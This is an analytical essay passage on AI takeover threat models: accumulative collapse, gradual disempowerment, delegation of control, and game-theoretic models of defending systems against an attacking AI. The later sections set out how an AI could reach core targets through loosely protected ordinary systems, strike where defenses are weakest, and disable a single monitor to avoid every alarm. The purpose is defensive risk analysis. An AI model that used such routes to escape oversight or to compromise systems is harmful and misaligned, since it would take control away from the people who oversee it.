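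Breadth can also come from many separate harms that no AI coordinates. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. In the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by one superintelligent AI. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

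The decisive path starts with a single AI that can reach nearly every part of the economy. Each gain in resources makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts this growth. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each damage the few institutions they affect. The damage spreads from one institution to another, and society gets worse at repairing it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has flooded public debate with convincing falsehoods, exposed household devices to criminals, expanded surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust anyone resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

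A simple example shows why the order of events matters. Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience. Disruptions remove 8 points a year, and it normally repairs all the damage. If mistrust and unemployment reduce its repairs to 5 points a year, it loses 3 points a year and has 40 left after 20 years. A blackout that removes 50 points would then cause a collapse, although the society could have survived it at the start. Anyone judging each year's disruption separately would have seen little reason for alarm.

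Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

Her scenario also ends in ruin without any AI taking control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can disrupt people's lives enough for them to lose control even if no AI gains it. Accumulative collapse is therefore a different danger from takeover, although a society with 40 points of resilience would also be easier to take over than one with 100.

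### Losing control when no AI plans it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an outcome closer to takeover that no AI has to plan. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying for labor, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coup plotters have always needed.

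If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence they have because their work is needed, without anyone attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less. Competition would keep the process going. A company that insisted on human review would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that limited military AI would worry about rivals that had no limits.

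Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. If people lose their wages and the state supports them with money from AI profits, they can still buy food, but they rely on government payments and the government no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have little say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In the extreme version, they can't afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

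Better security wouldn't block this route, because nobody breaches anything. Nor would making each AI do what its owner wants, since every AI might already be doing that. Whether the result counts as a takeover is debatable, because people would have agreed to each step and there might be no single AI in charge at the end. But if the AIs turned out to have goals of their own, they would already hold the positions that Christiano worries about.

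### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required* argues that a superintelligent AI with goals incompatible with human survival wouldn't have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people would enthusiastically give it control of them. The essay, which also answers five counterarguments, is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gives only its author's views.

| Counterargument | Reply |
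|---|---|
| People won't let AI into crucial systems | They already connect the best AI they can get to anything it might improve, so the most dangerous AI will probably be running much of the economy |
| People will keep control and won't let AI act in ways they don't understand | An investment firm that studies every trade its AI recommends will earn less than one that follows the advice blindly |
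| People will remove an AI that starts acting in such ways | If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it means letting 100 people die |
| People will agree on drastic action, such as shutting down much of the power grid | In 1931 the US government considered cutting off electricity for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison, but dropped the idea after an outcry |
| People will act in time | AI will become too powerful without crossing a clear line, and some experts will always argue that one more step is safe |

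The investment example leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the firm that follows its AI blindly earns $10,000 a day more than its cautious rival, but has a 1% chance each day of losing $2 million. Its expected losses are $20,000 a day, so the cautious firm does better in the long run. Competition discourages recklessness when the reckless firm bears the losses. In a takeover, almost all of the harm would fall on everyone else, so the firm would have much less reason to be careful. That difference supports the essay's conclusion better than the investment example does.

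The Edison story is also weak evidence about emergencies, because a tribute isn't worth a single death. Governments closed schools and businesses in 2020, at enormous cost, to slow the spread of a virus, but by then people could see that it was killing patients. If an AI behaved well until it was ready to take over, governments would have much less evidence to justify a shutdown.

### How far delegation has gone

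In response to the US Census Bureau's broader question about AI use, 22% of American firms said they were using it in July 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

These companies may not have given AI the authority to make decisions. A firm might use AI only to draft letters that an employee checks and sends. For a takeover, it matters whether an AI can spend money, change software or operate machinery without approval, and whether anyone could overrule it in time. If one in ten of the large companies scaling agents gave them this authority, that would be 4% of all large companies, compared with the 40% that are scaling agents.

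Neither survey figure measures the real fraction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it more directly, by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

Authority can also shift without any formal change. A minister who signs whatever an AI recommends still holds office but has stopped making the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, warns against treating all deference as disempowerment. Following good advice is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. The study also predicts that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with autonomous AIs. Early losses of authority may therefore look like ordinary teamwork, and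 a survey of AI use wouldn't distinguish them from the use of a helpful tool.

The same problem could be more serious in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of human control until they have already given up their authority.

### Rival models, reversals and time to notice

Institutions that use competing models might be able to have them check each other. Christiano agrees that this would work against a single misbehaving AI. It would fail if the AI doing the checking had the same fault, or if it joined a takeover because it expected the takeover to succeed. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps most when they train their models in different ways. Using several suppliers would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which rival AIs could each serve their owners faithfully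 while people in general lost influence.

Many firms could also probably return to human control today without much difficulty. This gets harder as experienced staff leave and nobody trains replacements. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in their skills once they see that AI will soon replace them. A company could preserve those skills by having its staff do the work without AI from time to time, but it would be paying for skills it rarely used, and its competitors might avoid that expense.

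A slow handover should give people time to notice, though it may be faster than it sounds. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* presents a mathematical model of the AI work that goes into building new AI. Some of this work makes later systems easier to oversee, and some makes them harder. Under the modelers' central assumptions, the work that makes oversight harder settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% they treat as high risk.

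The model has no single handover that people could prevent. In the typical failure, the harmful share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI starts to contribute as much as people do to building new AI. In the fastest failures, this takes about five months. Warning signs usually appear, but every path that ends well looks almost the same as one that ends badly. The exact figures deserve little weight, partly because the model assumes that all misbehavior carries over to later systems, which the modelers accept is not true today. The model also covers only AI development, and other industries might hand over control more slowly.

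Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that people would notice and fight back. He objects that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and film and television writers have gone on strike for rules on its use. Many workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organize. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

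Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it became a threat. In *What failure looks like*, some countries try to slow down but quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

He is probably right that people wouldn't slide into dependence without a struggle. But the struggle itself could be dangerous if AI systems already ran essential services. A violent conflict over automation would make it harder for people to respond to a failure, just as the war does in the example of the ten systems.

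## How much complete defensive coverage is worth

Protecting 90 of 100 important systems could make a takeover practically impossible or achieve almost nothing, depending on how many the AI needs to compromise. Defenders have limited money and staff, so they have to choose between protecting the remaining ten, protecting a few systems much better, and cutting the connections between systems. The first option increases *coverage*, the share of possible targets that defenders protect to a given standard.

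### One hundred systems

Suppose an AI attacks 100 systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised if it is protected and a 50% chance if it isn't. The numbers in this section's worked examples are all illustrative.

If any one system is enough for a takeover, the defenders are safe only if all 100 hold. With 90 protected, the chance of that is

$$0.99^{90} \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.0004$$

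so the AI succeeds 99.96% of the time. With all 100 protected, the chance that every system holds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the AI still succeeds about 63% of the time.

If the AI must capture 30 systems, 90% coverage is more than enough. Even if it captured all ten unprotected systems, it would need another 20 from the protected group, where it captures fewer than one on average. Its chance of success is less than one in a billion billion.

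| Systems protected | AI's chance if any one is enough | AI's chance if 30 must fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Almost 100% | 13% |
| 70 | Almost 100% | Less than 1 in a million |
| 90 | 99.96% | Negligible |
| 95 | 98.8% | Negligible |
| 99 | 82% | Negligible |
| 100 | 63% | Negligible |

When compromising one system is enough for a takeover, most of the benefit of defense comes from protecting the last few systems. Going from 90 protected systems to 95 lowers the risk by about one percentage point, while going from 99 to 100 lowers it by 18 points. Defenders who expect to stop at 90 might as well spend the money on something else.

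Complete coverage isn't enough either unless the protection is very good. The defenders would have to reduce each system's chance of being compromised from 1% to about 0.05% to bring the total risk down to 5%. If there were only three systems and the AI needed to compromise just one, a 1.7% chance for each would give the same total risk.

These results would change if the systems could fail from a common cause. If the only danger were a 1% chance of a flaw that let the AI compromise all 100 systems, its chance of success would be 1% whether it needed one system or 30.

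### Core targets and the systems around them

Now suppose that none of the 100 systems is enough for a takeover, but that any one of three core targets is. These might be an AI developer's main computing cluster and two military command systems. Each core target has a 1% chance of falling to a direct attack, so the AI succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%$$

If the ordinary systems are no help in reaching the core, the risk is 3% whether the defenders protect all of them or none.

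However, ordinary systems often help attackers. *Morshed* (2020), a paper on security investment, gives the example of an attacker who gets the password to a power plant's control software and uses it to try to alter a generator. In July, agents similarly used OpenAI's package store to reach a research cluster.

To include this, suppose that once any of the 100 ordinary systems falls, each core target's chance of falling rises from 1% to 20%. The chance that at least one core target falls is then $1 - 0.8^3$, or 48.8%. If $F$ is the chance that at least one ordinary system falls, the total risk is

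$$0.488F + 0.030(1-F)$$

With 90 systems protected, $F$ is 99.96% and the risk is about 49%. With all 100 protected, $F$ is 63% and the risk is about 32%. In both cases, the risk from the three core targets is at least ten times the 3% they gave in isolation, although their own defenses are no weaker.

The defenders could instead leave coverage at 90% and isolate the core. If that reduced each core target's chance of being compromised after an ordinary breach from 20% to 2%, the total risk would be about 6%. Protecting the last ten ordinary systems would reduce it only to 32%. However, isolation might be much more expensive, and people who work with the core targets need access to them.

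The risk also depends on which ordinary systems the defenders protect. Suppose only five of the 100 connect to the core. Defenders who protect only those five face a risk of about 5%. If they protected the other 95 instead, they could truthfully report 95% coverage but would face a risk of about 47%.

A short list of decisive targets makes wide coverage unimportant only if those targets are isolated from all other systems. Otherwise, defenders also have to protect the systems an attacker could use to reach them, and the list of systems to protect may no longer be short.

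### Weakest links and best shots

Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defines a *weakest-link* case, in which a community gets only as much of a shared good as its smallest contributor provides. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s contribution, the community gets

$$X = \min_i x_i$$

His example was a ring of dikes around an island, where the sea comes in over the lowest section. In a *best-shot* case, only the largest contribution counts. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies both cases to computer security and illustrates the best-shot case with a city that has several walls, of which only the highest matters.

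If an AI can take over by capturing any one of 100 systems, the defenders are in the weakest-link case. If it must capture all 100, they are in the best-shot case, because one system that holds is enough to stop it. If it must capture 30, they are in between.

The distinction affects who invests in defense. In the weakest-link case, an owner gains nothing by making its system more secure than the least secure one, so the owner with the least to gain relative to the cost determines everyone's security. Varian finds that the system becomes less reliable as the number of owners grows, because a larger group is more likely to include an owner for whom security is very expensive. A small contractor whose network leads to a military command system would itself lose little in a breach, and might reasonably decide that better security isn't worth the money.

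Varian shows that making owners pay for any failure is generally not enough to fix this. A court or regulator has to set a standard of care and make any owner who falls below it pay for a failure. A standard would also reassure each owner that the others were making an effort. Without that reassurance, they may all settle for poor security because each expects the others to.

In the best-shot case, people tend to leave the work to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested both cases in the laboratory and found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. Relying on redundancy is therefore risky, because if any one of several AI companies could prevent a takeover by keeping a well-tested AI ready to help, each might expect a competitor to pay for it.

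### Where the attacker strikes

In these models, nobody is trying to get past the dikes or walls. In the 100-system example, the AI attacks every system, however many resources that takes. A real attacker has limited resources and can choose where to use them. Economists have studied that choice with games between an attacker and a defender.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the resources committed there. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if each front favors the defender. The expected benefit of defending is then no greater than the value of the resources it uses, so the defender sometimes surrenders without committing any.

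Surrender can be very common. Let $v_D$ be the value of success to the defender, $v_A$ its value to the attacker and $n$ the number of targets. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the probability that the defender fights, when $v_D$ is below $(n-1)v_A$, as

$$\frac{v_D}{(n-1)v_A}$$

With 100 targets, a defender who values winning as much as the attacker does would fight only about 1% of the time. People defending humanity's future might value it highly enough to fight anyway, but a company that counts only its own losses might not.

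*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) analyzes a game in which the side that commits more resources to a target always wins it. In an equilibrium of this game, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. When the attacker needs to win only one target, it attacks at most one in every equilibrium. It chooses that target at random, because a predictable attack would be easy to block.

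In one equilibrium, the defender picks a random level of protection and applies it equally to every target. If the attacker's strongest strike is too weak for one target, it would fail at all of them, so adding a second, weaker strike would use more resources without improving the attacker's chances. The defender has to spend resources protecting every target, while the attacker spends them on only one attack.

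Kovenock and Roberson also allow some groups of targets to back each other up, so that the attacker has to capture the whole group. Their measure of the defender's exposure counts each target that is sufficient alone as 1, and a group of $m$ backups as $1/m$. Three single targets and one group of 30 backups would give an exposure of

$$3 + \frac{1}{30} \approx 3.03$$

In equilibrium the attacker chooses among them in proportion to these numbers, so about 99% of its attacks hit one of the three single targets. Adding backups can therefore protect a target without making it any harder to breach. Similarly, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find that an attacker that wants to disconnect a network attacks a single, randomly chosen minimal set of points whose loss would disconnect it. Such a set corresponds to a sufficient set.

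People don't always play as the theory predicts. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play both games with four targets. In the game where the stronger side wins for certain, attackers struck one target or none in 81–89% of rounds, close to the prediction. In Clark and Konrad's game, the attacker's best strategy is to strike all four, because each attack has a separate chance of success. Attackers struck all four in only 24% of rounds when their prize was small and 32% when it was larger. They struck one target or none more than half the time.

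Attacking only one target seems to have been a mistake in that game. Kovenock and colleagues found that, excluding players who drastically overspent, attacks on all four targets earned more on average. They suggest that the students found it natural to focus on the one target they needed. An AI might not share this habit, so defenders shouldn't assume it will attack one target at a time just because human attackers often do.

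When each side has a fixed budget instead of paying for what it uses, the number of targets has a simple effect. According to Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a defender of $n$ targets does only as well as if it had one target and the attacker had $n$ times as much money. With a defender's budget of $X$ and an attacker's budget of $Y$, the defender holds everything with probability

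$$1 - \frac{nY}{2X}$$

as long as $X$ is at least $nY$. Defending 100 targets with 95% success would take 1,000 times the attacker's budget, and defending three would take 30 times. Sides in this model have to stay within their budgets only on average, and both can move resources freely between targets. Real defenders have less freedom, because a government can't turn a hospital's security staff into guards for a missile base overnight.

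### Not knowing which targets matter

These games usually assume that both sides know which targets matter. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (2023) also assumes that attacker and defender both know how every part of the network connects and what the other side wants. Nobody knows this much about AI takeover. Analysts still disagree about whether stolen model weights would be enough for a takeover.

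Suppose defenders isolate and protect the three core targets they know about, each with a 1% chance of falling. There is also a 10% chance that they have overlooked a fourth target, which is sufficient alone and has a 50% chance of falling. If the fourth target exists, the risk is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \times 0.5 \approx 51\%$$

The average risk across both possibilities is about 8%, compared with the 3% the defenders thought they faced. If they had protected everything to the same standard, including the target they didn't know was important, the risk would have stayed at about 3%. Wide coverage can therefore be worthwhile as insurance, even if all the core targets are isolated.

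The attacker may also know which systems are unprotected, which makes partial coverage less valuable. In the first example, any one of 100 systems is enough. If the AI can attack only one before people stop it, and 90 are protected, an AI that chooses at random succeeds about 6% of the time. An AI that can tell which systems are unprotected succeeds 50% of the time. Its chance is still 50% when 99 are protected, and falls only when the defenders protect the last one.

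Kovenock and Roberson assume that the attacker can't see the defenses before choosing what to attack. They think this assumption suits cases such as border patrols, where defenders can hide their resources or move them quickly. They add that when the attacker can see the defenses, defenders who give their most vulnerable targets extra protection may reveal which targets those are. For example, an AI might infer from a sudden security upgrade at one obscure contractor that the contractor's network leads to an important target.

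Attackers can also respond to defenses by changing their route. In *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security* (2021), the attacker sees the defenses and takes the path that will do the most damage. Suppose two paths lead to the same core target, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with 15%. If the defenders reduce the first to 1%, the attacker switches to the second, and the risk falls only from 20% to 15%.

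The same model assumes that spending $x$ on a system multiplies its chance of being compromised by $e^{-x}$, and that the chances along a path multiply together. If both paths pass through one login server, spending one unit on that server reduces the risk on both by 63%. If the defenders instead split the unit equally between two separate systems, one on each path, they reduce the risk on each path by only 39%. So protecting a system that every path passes through is better than dividing the money equally among all systems, provided the defenders have found all the paths.

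*Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) reaches the related conclusion that making every system equally hard to attack is not particularly effective against attacks that spread. In its model, a system falls faster the more of its neighbors the attacker has captured, and the attacker plans the order in which to capture systems. But finding the best order is a very hard computational problem, which also makes it hard for the defender to predict what a clever attacker would do.

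### Repeated attempts

The 3% risk for three isolated core targets covers one round of attacks. If the AI can try again every month, with the same independent chance each time, it will have succeeded within two years with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 52\%$$

Many copies of an AI could make these attempts much faster than one a month.

However, repetition helps only if each attempt is a new chance. The 3% might instead be our uncertainty about whether the core targets have a flaw the AI can find. In that case, its chance over two years is still 3%, because if there is no such flaw, every attempt will fail. Copies of one model are particularly likely to repeat each other's failures. A new software version or a more capable model could create a new chance, so the real figure is probably between 3% and 52%.

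Failed attempts can also expose the AI. Let $p$ be its chance of success in each round, and let $d$ be the chance that a failed round leads people to stop it for good. If it keeps trying until it either succeeds or people stop it, its overall chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}$$

| Chance that a failed round ends the campaign | AI's overall chance of success, with $p$ = 3% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
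| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

Doubling the chance of stopping the AI after a failure helps about as much as halving its chance of success in each round. Defenders who can't make a core target harder to breach may still be able to notice more of the failed attacks on it.

*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) makes the assumption in the last row of the table, that if an attack fails at any point along its path, the defenders detect the attacker and remove it from the network. That is optimistic when the attacker is an AI with many copies, because the defenders might remove one and miss the rest. The paper also assumes that the defenders respond immediately, which OpenAI's responders didn't manage to do in July.

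### Detection along a chain

An attack can also attract attention even when every step succeeds. If each step in a chain has an independent 5% chance of exposing the AI, it gets through 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time. At 1% per step, that rises to about 72%. A long chain therefore protects a target only if somebody is monitoring the steps reasonably well.

Detection can be worth more than complete coverage when an AI can reach core systems through ordinary ones. In the earlier case, with 90 of 100 ordinary systems protected, the risk was 49%. Suppose the AI must also take four more steps to get from an ordinary system to the core, and each step has a 20% chance of leading people to stop it. It would complete all four about 41% of the time, which would reduce the total risk to about 20%. Protecting the last ten ordinary systems instead would reduce it only to 32%.

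Compulsory delays like those in Luuk's simulation would give responders more time to act on an alert. But the four chances of detection are independent only if they don't rely on the same monitoring. If one system monitors all four steps, an AI that disables it avoids all four alarms, so defenders should count that system among the core targets they protect.
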